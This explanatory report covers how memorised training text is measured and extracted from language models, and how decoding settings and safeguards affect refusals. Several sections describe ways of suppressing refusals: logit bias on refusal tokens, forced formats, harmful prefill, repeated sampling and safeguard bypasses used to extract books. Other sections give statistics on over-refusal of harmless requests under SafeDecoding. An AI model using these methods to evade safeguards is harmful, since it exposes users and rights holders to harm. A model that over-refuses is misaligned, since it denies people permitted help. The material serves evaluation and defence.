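No model can memorise all of its training text, so repetition strongly influences what it keeps. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this with phone numbers that appear with varying frequency in the training data of Pythia 2.8B, an open research model. The more often a number appeared, the more likely the model was to reproduce it.

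### Telling memorised text from predictable text

A model has memorised a passage if the passage is stored in its parameters, but extraction concerns only what the model outputs. A model may have memorised a passage that would not appear in any realistic number of samples. It may also output a training passage it never memorised, because the words were easy to guess or already in the prompt.

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 exactly. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) states the condition formally. Every token xᵢ of the continuation must be the model's most probable next token:

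xᵢ = argmaxᵥ p(v | prefix, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A match is evidence of memorisation only if the model could not have guessed the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often guessing succeeds. They used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, and gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and of 5,000 similar passages dating from after its training ended. The table shows how often greedy decoding produced the exact continuation of a training passage, next to the false-positive rate the researchers calculated from the unseen passages. That rate is slightly higher than the share of unseen passages whose continuations the model matched.

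| Length of continuation | Training passages matched | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model cannot have memorised the unseen passages, so about 24% of the apparent extractions at 10 tokens could be guesses. At 50 tokens, the model matched only one supposedly unseen passage, and that text was in its training data.

When a test gives each passage a score, such as its probability, the same comparison can set a threshold. With N unseen passages, the evaluator calculates

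p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 4,999 unseen passages match or beat a training passage's score, the training passage's p-value is 0.1%. An evaluator who claims memorisation only at or below that level will wrongly flag at most 1 in 1,000 unseen passages on average. This holds only if the training and unseen passages are alike in source, format and length. At about this level, after subtracting the expected false alarms, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorisation for 2.64% of the 50-token continuations but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones, even though the 10-token test produced many more matches.

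Comparing training text with unseen text also exposes prompts that supply the answer themselves. A chat model asked to repeat a sentence will copy unseen text as readily as training text. A subtler method searches for a short prompt that produces a chosen quotation. With Llama 2 13B, this method worked equally well on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training. Its success with the Gretzky line therefore does not show that the model had memorised it.

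### Counting more than one attempt

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the results of a prefix test as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover. The tester has an advantage because they can use real training text as prompts. But greedy decoding produces only one continuation per prompt, so the test may miss training text that a user could get by sampling many.

Hayes and colleagues therefore define a passage as (n, p)-extractable if the chance that at least one of n samples matches it exactly is p or more. If a single sample matches with probability p_z, the condition is

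1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

This is the same formula as for repeated harmful responses, but here the evaluator knows the exact target and can compute p_z without sampling. The model processes the true passage once, as in teacher forcing, and p_z is the product of the passage's token probabilities under the decoding rule.

Take a continuation of 50 tokens. The model ranks 49 of them first, each with a probability of 0.97. It ranks the other one second, with a probability of 0.35, behind a wrong token with 0.60. A single sample at T = 1 reproduces the passage with probability

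0.97⁴⁹ × 0.35 = 0.079

Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token and so never produces the passage, and the standard test therefore reports no extraction. But a user who draws 29 samples has a 90% chance of getting the passage at least once.

The next table shows the same passage under other decoding rules. For simplicity, it assigns the remaining probability at each position to one other token.

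| Rule | Chance per sample | Samples needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | Never |
| T = 0.1 | 0.45% | 506 |
| T = 0.5 | 24.1% | 9 |
| T = 1 | 7.9% | 29 |
| T = 2 | 0.013% | About 17,300 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 36.8% | 6 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.5 | 0 | Never |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 triples the risk because it makes the 49 easy tokens almost certain, which outweighs the drop in the second-ranked token's probability. At T = 0.1, sampling is close to greedy decoding and the passage becomes rare again. A nucleus of 0.9 removes the wrong alternatives at the easy positions and keeps the target at the hard one, but a nucleus of 0.5 removes the target. However, if every token in a passage ranked first with a probability of at least 0.5, a nucleus of 0.5 would make extraction certain. No single temperature or cutoff is therefore safest for all memorised text.

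Hayes and colleagues give a real example from Pythia 12B. The model ranked every token of the continuation first except the 37th, which it ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token at that point and did not recover, but top-k sampling with k = 40 reproduced the passage 16.2% of the time.

They deliberately set no standard values for n and p. Someone trying to extract a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success in thousands of attempts may be enough. For such data, an evaluator should choose a large n and a small p. A generic phrase may not justify the same caution.

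### How much the greedy test misses

Hayes and colleagues ran both tests on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. They used top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1. For Pythia 2.8B, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of the emails, while the highest rate with repeated sampling was 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The gap between the two tests was wider for the larger model and for text repeated more often in the training data.

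The highest rates may include emails that were merely predictable, because with unlimited samples any passage counts as extracted unless top-k has removed one of its tokens. To check this, the researchers also tested emails that were not in Pythia 2.8B's training data. With p at 0.9 and 500,000 samples, the test counted 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the others as extracted, so most of the matches probably came from memorisation.

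The greedy test can overstate the risk from someone who draws only a few samples. With Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 samples per email for the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of extraction to reach the greedy rate. For the share with at least a 99.9% chance, it took more than 169.

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. But GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every n when p was the same for both models.

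### Adding up the near copies

Exact matching treats a copy with one changed comma as a failure. To include such copies, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of all continuations y that are close to the target:

near-verbatim risk = Σ p(y | prefix), over every y within distance ε of the target

The distance is usually the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The sum has too many terms to calculate directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two replacements. Sampling is an alternative, but reliably estimating a risk of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

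*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It runs a beam search that considers only the tokens the decoding rule allows, and calculates their probabilities under that rule. With top-k at k = 40 and a beam width of 20, the last step yields up to 800 complete texts. The method then adds up the probabilities of the texts within the chosen distance of the target.

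The total cannot exceed the true risk, because each probability is exact and the search can only miss texts. It is often close to the true risk, because a memorised text rarely departs from the model's most likely token. Any other token has a probability of at most 1/2, and (1/2)¹⁰ is less than 0.001, so a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the most likely token at most nine times. Beam search is good at finding such texts.

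The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per passage. In one test on *The Great Gatsby*, it found 89% of the risk measured with 10,000 samples. A variant saves further computation by dropping any partial text that can no longer come close enough to the target.

For OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, allowing up to five token changes and requiring a probability of at least 0.1%, the four ways of counting gave these extraction rates:

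| Decoding | Exact copies | Near copies included |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k, beam search bound | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates for passages written after the model was trained stayed near zero. For Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, counting near copies added 1,606 passages. The exact text had a probability of zero for 80% of them. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. For Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in the family, counting near copies added only 76 passages.

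A low result from this method does not show that a passage is safe, because the search may have dropped a near copy early on.

### Books in open-weight models

A model can have memorized nearly all of a book even if the average extraction rate over random passages is low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They started a new passage every ten characters through each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. The table shows the share of each book covered by continuations above a given probability.

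| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, although only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from it. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter* and some help at chapter breaks, the model produced nearly the whole book using beam search. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

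Prompt length can also change the result. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. This increase does not seem to be an artefact of longer prompts, since they extracted only the copyright notice from a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained.

Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, was also a check on the method. For one Books3 title, it reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. Extracting a passage from a book therefore does not show that the developer trained the model on that book, since the passage may also appear on many websites.

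Cooper and colleagues' later work on matched comparisons shows how much memorised text may be impractical to extract. They set a threshold for each book from the highest-scoring passage in a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that 100,000 samples would reproduce with 95% probability. Reproducing a passage that has a probability of 10⁻²¹ with the same 95% probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 samples a second.

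These thresholds depend on a single comparison book, and a more closely matched book might raise them. However, the claim of extensive memorisation does not depend on passages near the threshold. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 55.6% of the text still qualified at a threshold 100,000 times higher.

### Books in production models

Chat services add refusals and output filters, and their users cannot see token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract long passages from four such services in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* extracted in a single run for each model, and the cost of the main stage.

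| Model | Share of the book | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, which refused at first, but not those of Gemini and Grok. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them by risk. The researchers chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, yet most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4% was about 3,200 words. They recovered no text from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained.

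Repetition loops have also led models to output training text. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier research in which ChatGPT 3.5, asked to repeat a single word indefinitely, went on to output training data. The longest exact copy was just over 4,000 characters. An evaluator who finds a loop should therefore check the text after the loop before discarding the response as broken.

### What extraction figures show about ordinary use

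In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels, then prompted them with plot summaries of scenes from other books. By their measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, and the longest verbatim passage exceeded 460 words. They argue that such output could substitute for the originals, which would matter in copyright cases.

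Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls the measure behind the headline figures invalid. The measure counts any run of five matching words as memorised, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools the matches from 100 responses to each prompt. A five-word match can be an ordinary phrase, and a detailed summary in the prompt may already contain most of its words. Cooper accepts that the longest passages are real extraction and that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text.

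The current version of Liu and colleagues' paper includes a breakdown by match length, which Cooper says was missing. When the fine-tuning data came from a different author, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. So the long matches covered roughly 3% of a book on average, although GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in matches of that length. The paper also compares the test books with unrelated text to estimate how many matches arise by chance.

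That comparison does not settle whether the summaries give away the text. To settle it, the researchers would need to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, as Cooper recommends. One of their results suggests that the effect could be large. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on artificial stories, a condition they describe as yielding little extraction.

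Cooper's criticism of the headline percentages is convincing and also weakens the claim about substitution. The matches are scattered through about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and someone would need the book to find them and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the responses from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. Cooper co-wrote most of the measurement studies described here and so is not neutral, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

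None of these studies measures how often ordinary users receive memorised text, which also depends on how often people enter a suitable prompt. If a passage has a probability of 0.1% after its true opening, it would come out about 1,000 times if a million users each entered that opening. The 2025 book study notes that nobody would realistically copy a book with 50-token prompts, since they would need half of the text to get the other half. Its result for *Harry Potter* is more relevant to practical copying because the prompt was only a few words long.

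### Removing duplicates, masking the loss and blocking matches

Removing duplicates of a passage from the training data means that memorising it lowers the total loss by less. If a developer cuts 1,000 copies to one, the reduction in loss shrinks by 99.9%. But copies are hard to find. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages they had extracted. An exact search missed about 90% of those over 150 words, while a search that ignored capitals and punctuation missed only about 13%. A program that removes only exact duplicates would therefore keep many of these copies. Copies of famous quotations are even harder to find because they appear inside thousands of otherwise different documents.

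Loss masking leaves some tokens out of the loss, so that training never rewards the model for predicting them in that passage. Suppose a developer masks 12 of a passage's 50 tokens, and the model learns the other 38 with a probability of 0.97 each. If it can guess each masked token with a probability of only 0.5, the chance of an exact copy is

0.97³⁸ × 0.5¹² = 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000, compared with 22% without masking. If the masked tokens are easy to guess, at 0.9 each, the chance is still 9%. Masking therefore protects a random account number better than a common phrase.

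The mask also has to cover the same tokens in every copy. If the developer masks a random quarter of the tokens each time, a given token has only a 0.1% chance of being masked in every one of five copies. Near copies can cause the same problem if the masked positions depend on the surrounding text. Even when masking works, the model may produce a near copy by reproducing the 38 unmasked tokens with a few substitutions between them.

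A developer can block exact matches during decoding. The program keeps an index of protected text, and before each draw it sets to zero the probability of any token that would complete a run of, say, 50 tokens from the index. No such run can then appear in the output. But the output can differ by one token and then return to the original wording, so a text that is 98% identical can pass. Of the 1,606 additional passages that near-copy matching found for Llama 2 70B, 80% had no chance of appearing exactly, so a filter for those exact passages would not have blocked the near copies.

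A shorter limit would stop more near copies but would also interrupt ordinary writing. In the Wikipedia test, OLMo 2 produced the exact next ten tokens for nearly 2% of passages it had never seen. A filter could ignore spacing and punctuation or allow a few changed words, but this would require more computation and cause more false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that Google's filter for Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response in place of text from a recognised book, which lowered some of their scores. Ahmed and colleagues still obtained three quarters of *Harry Potter* from the same model.

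Blocking also leaves the memorised text in the parameters, and so does teaching the model to refuse. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B and found coverage of up to 92% in the base model, 10.5% to 24.5% after instruction tuning, and 49.7% to 80.3% after further fine-tuning on novels. These percentages use the disputed five-word measure, but the longest exact passage from the base model was 2,680 words, far too long to be a guess. A company that releases a model's weights cannot rely on a decoding filter, because anyone who runs the model can remove the filter.

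## Deciding which controls to offer and which safeguards to add

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides which decoding settings users can change and which checks run on each response. Most settings are useful to ordinary users, but some also let a user make refusals less likely. The company can remove a risky setting, or keep it and add a safeguard that acts during generation. The main drawbacks of safeguards are slower responses and more refusals of harmless requests.

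### What each control offers and risks

Temperature and truncation let users choose between variety and predictability. Someone writing a story may want ten different openings, but a program that sorts invoices should give the same answer every time. The risk that a model will fail to refuse harmful requests is clearest at temperatures near or above 1. Capping the temperature would not protect memorised text, because some passages are easiest to extract at moderate temperatures.

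Prefill gives users control over how a response begins. According to Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, users could skip introductory remarks, enforce a data format such as JSON, and keep a role-play character consistent. But a user can also supply a harmful opening, which a shallowly aligned model tends to continue.

Token probabilities show how confident a model is, and developers use them to rank possible answers. They also help an attacker compare prompts. Suppose one wording has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a compliant opening and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Telling them apart by sampling would take thousands of responses, but two requests would be enough if the service returned the relevant probabilities. Returning probabilities for only the few most likely tokens would usually hide such small values. Detailed probabilities also make it easier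 to train a copy of the model, because they carry more information than a single sampled token.

A token bias is a number that the user adds to a token's logit. It can keep an unwanted word out of the text or restrict an answer to "yes" or "no". A bias of b multiplies a token's odds against every unbiased token by exp(b), so a user can also make refusals less likely by giving a negative bias to the tokens that begin them. In the earlier first-token example, a bias of −5 on both refusal tokens would raise compliant openings from 3.8% to 82%. The model could still refuse in other words or later in the response, so the share of harmful responses might rise by less.

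A forced output format makes a response easy for other software to read. At each step, the decoding program removes every token that would break the format. This can also prevent refusals, since a response that must start with a curly bracket cannot start with "I'm sorry". The model may still be able to refuse inside a text field, but not if the format allows only fixed labels. A provider can reduce this risk by including a refusal option in every format.

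### What Anthropic has restricted

Anthropic has gradually removed several of these controls from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its Claude models. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| Date | Model | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Users can set temperature or top-p, but not both |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | No prefill |
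| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Same as Opus 4.7 |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Same as Opus 4.7 |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Error if a request forces the model to call a tool |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | Sampling settings and prefill can each cause an error |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling settings, prefill and forced tool calls among the features that cause an error on that model. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests.

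The release notes give no reason for these restrictions. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Sonnet 5 recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* suggests structured outputs as one replacement for forced tool calls, so developers can still require a response to follow their format.

Sampling settings can also affect watermarking, which marks text as AI-generated. Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values for temperature, top-p and top-k, but Anthropic warns that text generated with them might not carry its watermark.

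Fixed settings make a refusal test simpler because testers have only one decoding configuration to cover. But outside testers can no longer run a greedy test on these models, so they need several samples per prompt. They also need to check that a setting took effect. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, says that temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on Opus 4.7 requests sent through it. A tester who set the temperature to 0 there could mistake sampled responses for greedy ones.

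Fixing the temperature does not reduce the risk at that temperature, so repeated attempts can still succeed. Other providers set their own limits, which can change with each model, so a test report should give the date and the model version.

### Why limits do not bind open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights chooses the program that turns its logits into text, so they control every decoding setting and can remove any separate classifier or filter. A company that hosts an open-weight model can restrict its own customers, but not people who run the model elsewhere.

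Released weights include only the protections trained into them, such as those from safety training that extends beyond the first few tokens. Further fine-tuning can weaken even these protections. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore test the model without external safeguards and at settings the developer would never offer as a service.

### Refusal-gated decoding

Some safeguards aim to keep refusals reliable while still letting users choose a high temperature. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, start from a simple idea, which is to generate a greedy response first, return it if it is a refusal, and otherwise sample a new one. Generating two full responses nearly doubles the waiting time. Their method shortens the first one:

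1. The program processes the prompt once and stores the calculations for reuse.
2. It begins a response with greedy decoding. After each token, it compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
3. As soon as the text cannot match any opening on the list, the program discards it and samples a new response to the original prompt at the user's chosen temperature.
4. If the text still matches when the response ends or reaches its maximum length, the program returns the greedy refusal.

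For example, the greedy probe continues after "I", which could still become "I cannot", but stops after "I think", which matches nothing on the list. The program discards the probe before it samples, so a sampled response has the same distribution as it would without the gate.

The list combines common refusal phrases with openings specific to each model. To find the model-specific openings, the researchers collected refusals that the common phrases had missed. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the responses that began with it were refusals. This added 2 to 20 openings per model.

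Howard and colleagues tested the method on seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. Their main measure was the share of sampled responses that were still coherent refusals, counting only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. At T = 2.0, this share averaged 91.9% with ordinary sampling and 98.3% with the gate. The gate increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3% for requests that the models did not refuse.

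The benefit is smaller at ordinary temperatures. Averaging the paper's results at T = 1 in the same way gives 96.8% with ordinary sampling and 98.6% with the gate. At either temperature, the gate helps more against someone who repeats a prompt many times. With ten samples per prompt at T = 2.0, the share of greedily refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. When the gate recognises a refusal, it returns the same greedy response each time, apart from small numerical differences, so repeating the prompt rarely gets around the refusal and the flip rate falls.

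The gate could also protect a model whose fine-tuning has made compliance more likely without changing the top-ranked token. In the earlier example, the gate would return the refusal every time. It could therefore help a company that fine-tunes models for customers and hosts them itself, though Howard and colleagues did not test this case.

A variant skips the probe when a small classifier can confidently predict whether the greedy response will be a refusal. The classifier reads the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, and if it is confident, the program goes straight to greedy decoding or sampling. This reduced the added delay to at most 0.5%, although for six of the seven models the timing left out the time spent reading the activations. For the Llama model, the timing included this step, and the added delay was about 0.2%.

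### What the gate misses

The gate preserves a model's greedy refusals and adds none of its own. On the largest set of harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 73.7% under greedy decoding and 75.7% with the gate at T = 2.0. The refusal rate with the gate can be slightly higher because the model, when sampled, refuses some prompts that it answers under greedy decoding.

The probe does not protect against prompts that make a compliant opening the most probable one. A successful jailbreak can do this, as can a harmful prefill, because the probe would continue from the harmful text. The study provides little evidence about jailbreaks. The largest prompt set came from WildJailbreak, but the researchers used only its plainly worded requests.

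The gate also misses refusals with unusual openings. It sent 20.3% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals to sampling, compared with 2.5% of Llama's. About four in five of the resulting Qwen samples were still refusals, so only 4.3% of the samples for greedily refused prompts were not coherent refusals. Most missed refusals opened by changing the subject, objecting to the request, or declining in words not on the list. Very few began as if the model would comply.

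The gate can also reduce how often models answer harmless requests, because it preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones. At T = 2.0, the share of harmless prompts that the models answered was between 0.2 and 8.1 percentage points lower with the gate than with ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling sometimes turns a mistaken refusal into an answer. The gate prevents this change but not the reverse, from an answer to a refusal.

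Responses in the study had at most 128 tokens, so the results do not cover harm that appears late in a long response. Reasoning before answering was also turned off in models that could do it. The three judge models' labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 45 of 50 responses. In the other five, the judge models labeled a non-refusal as a refusal, so the measured preservation rates may be slightly too high, with or without the gate.

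### Steering the first tokens with SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding can make a model refuse requests that it would otherwise answer. It runs a second copy of the model, the expert, which has had extra training in refusing harmful requests. For the first few tokens, the program moves the original model's probabilities towards the expert's:

p_new(x) = p(x) + α × [p_expert(x) − p(x)]

The program applies the formula to tokens that both models rank highly, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With α = 3, it adds three times the difference between the two models.

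Suppose the original model gives a refusal token a probability of 30% after a disguised harmful request, and the expert gives it 50%. The new probability is 0.3 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 90%. If the two probabilities are 2% and 30% after a harmless question about a sensitive subject, the new probability is 0.02 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.02), or 86%. Modest extra caution in the expert can therefore make the combined system refuse a harmless question.

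Howard and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with their gate on Llama 3.1 8B. SafeDecoding steered the first two tokens, and the model sampled the rest at T = 2.0. The first three rows of the table give the share of harmful requests refused, and the next three give the share of harmless requests answered.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Refusal gate | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
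| Harmful, XSTest | 91.3% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Harmful, WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| Harmless, JailbreakBench | 88.1% | 86.4% | 33.9% |
| Harmless, XSTest | 88.5% | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| Harmless, WildJailbreak | 93.0% | 91.9% | 70.9% |
| Added delay | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |

SafeDecoding refused far more harmful requests on WildJailbreak, but it also refused many harmless ones on all three sets. It added little delay because the expert affects only two tokens, but the expert needed its own graphics processor. The researchers used the standard SafeDecoding expert for Llama 3, a slightly older model than the one they tested, so a better-matched expert might refuse fewer harmless requests. Even so, a system that answers only a third of the harmless JailbreakBench requests is hardly usable as a general-purpose assistant. It might suit a narrow service where a mistaken refusal does little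 harm.

### Steering every token with SafeInfer

*SafeInfer*, by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, describes a method that uses examples of safe answers and a model trained to give harmful ones. Before deployment, the researchers show the main model harmful questions paired with safe answers. They average the activity of selected parts of the network over about 100 of these prompts and combine the averages into one vector. During generation, the program adds this vector, multiplied by 0.5, to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network.

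In the second phase, the program compares the adjusted model with another copy, which the researchers have fine-tuned on about 100 harmful answers. For each possible next token, it takes the higher of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Call the result C(x). The token's score is then

score(x) = p(x) − 0.99 × C(x)

Suppose the adjusted model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.40 and a compliant token 0.60, while the harmful model gives them 0.02 and 0.98. Taking the higher probability for each token gives 0.40 and 0.98, which become 0.29 and 0.71 after rescaling. The refusal token scores 0.11 and the compliant token −0.10, so the decoding rule selects the refusal token even though the adjusted model gave the compliant token a higher probability.

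Banerjee and colleagues tested the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The first three rows of the table give attack success rates, and the third row's rates are for whichever of five jailbreak methods succeeded most often against each system. The last row gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each system refused.

| Test | Original | SafeDecoding | SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
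| AdvBench, plain requests | 20.0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| HEx-PHI, plain requests | 49.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| AdvBench, best jailbreak | 52% | 13% | 7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.8% | 80.3% | 20.1% |

SafeInfer made the model much safer with few extra refusals of harmless requests. The model's score on school mathematics problems barely changed, from 22.3% to 22.1%. The first phase alone left an attack success rate of 23.6% on HEx-PHI, so the second phase accounted for most of the improvement on plain requests. SafeInfer worked less well on Mistral 7B, where the attack success rate on HEx-PHI fell only from 59.1% to 34.6%.

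GPT-4 judged whether each response raised ethical concerns, and the breadth of that question may explain the original Llama model's high rates. The paper also describes its measure of mistaken refusals inconsistently, since it says that only full compliance counts towards the refusal rate. Even so, the 80.3% for SafeDecoding fits the high rate of mistaken refusals that Howard and colleagues found with a different Llama model. SafeInfer did best on HarmEval, the researchers' own set of harmful questions, which they had also used to build both phases of the method.

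The SafeInfer paper does not report how much delay the method adds. SafeInfer runs a second model of the same size for every token, so it should need roughly twice the computation. The provider must also store a model it has trained to answer harmful requests, and protect that model from theft.

### Classifiers that read the output as it streams

A streaming classifier checks a response while the model writes it. Howard and colleagues explain that Constitutional Classifiers include one that scores the partial response at each token and can stop generation. It can react when a response becomes harmful later, unlike a check on the first few tokens. It can also catch harmful text that follows a prefill, a token bias or a jailbreak, if it recognises the text as harmful.

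Anthropic uses classifiers in this way with its Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, running them both on requests and during generation. It lists separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity on Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops a response, the API marks it as a refusal and usually names the policy area. The developer's software may already have received part of the text. The software must then remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, or further requests will also be refused.

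Anthropic distinguishes refusals that the model writes, refusals from a streaming classifier, and errors from checks on the input, and a refusal test needs to record each separately. A classifier refusal counts as a successful request, so a monitor that tracks only errors would miss it. Developers can also have refused requests sent automatically to another Claude model. A safety test of the finished product should include that second model, since it may answer requests that the first one refused.

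A classifier's size affects how much delay it adds. Howard and colleagues timed three classifiers that read only the prompt. Llama Guard 4, a separate model with 12 billion parameters, added between 4.5% and 18.7% to the median response time. Shieldstral, with 3 billion, added between 1.1% and 3.1%. A small probe on the main model's activations added between 0.6% and 1.8%. A streaming classifier may add more delay because it has to run throughout the response, although it can run alongside generation.

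As with the repeated checks in Any-Depth Alignment, false alarms can build up over a long response. But neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so false alarms should increase more slowly with length than if each token were an independent check. The release notes do not give error rates for Anthropic's classifiers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it measured low volumes of false positives for three categories, which included biology but not cybersecurity.

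If a classifier needs 40 tokens to recognise harm, the service would reveal up to 40 harmful tokens unless it held text back. Keeping the latest 50 tokens hidden would prevent this, but would delay the output by half a second if the model writes 100 tokens a second. The classifier would have to detect a short secret, such as a password, before the service released any of it.

The strong results of the Any-Depth Alignment classifier support checking throughout a response, but they come from open models and do not measure how well commercial classifiers work.

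### Backtracking

Backtracking lets a system discard part or all of a response and try again, which a left-to-right model can't otherwise do. A separate classifier can trigger it, or developers can train the model to write a special reset token when it detects a problem. Either way, the service has to hold back any text that might still be discarded.

Retrying reduces false refusals. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a system that stops at the first flag refuses 1% of harmless requests. Allowing one retry reduces this to 0.01%, if the two false alarms are independent. They often won't be, because a detector triggered by a subject may flag every response about it.

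The drawback is that each retry gives the model another chance to write something harmful that the detector misses. Let q be the chance that a response is harmful, and d the share of harmful responses that the detector catches. If the system retries until a response passes, and the detector never flags a harmless one, the chance that the final response is harmful is

q × (1 − d) / (1 − q × d)

With q at 10% and d at 90%, this is 1.1%, about the same as the 1% from stopping at the first flag. But if a jailbreak raises q to 90%, a harmful response gets through 47% of the time with retries, compared with 9% when the system stops at the first flag. A system that uses backtracking should therefore allow few retries before refusing, or make the model more cautious with each retry. An evaluator should test it on prompts where the model usually responds harmfully, because an average over ordinary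 requests would hide this failure.

### Matching each exposure to a response

No single safeguard covers every risk. Refusal-gated decoding protects refusals from high temperatures, while an output classifier can catch harmful text when the model answers a request. If the same jailbreak defeats both, combining them adds less protection than their separate test results suggest, so an evaluator should test them together.

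Some protections act on accounts instead of text. Since October 2026, companies that build on Claude have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request. Anthropic can then restrict one customer who keeps sending harmful requests without restricting the whole company.

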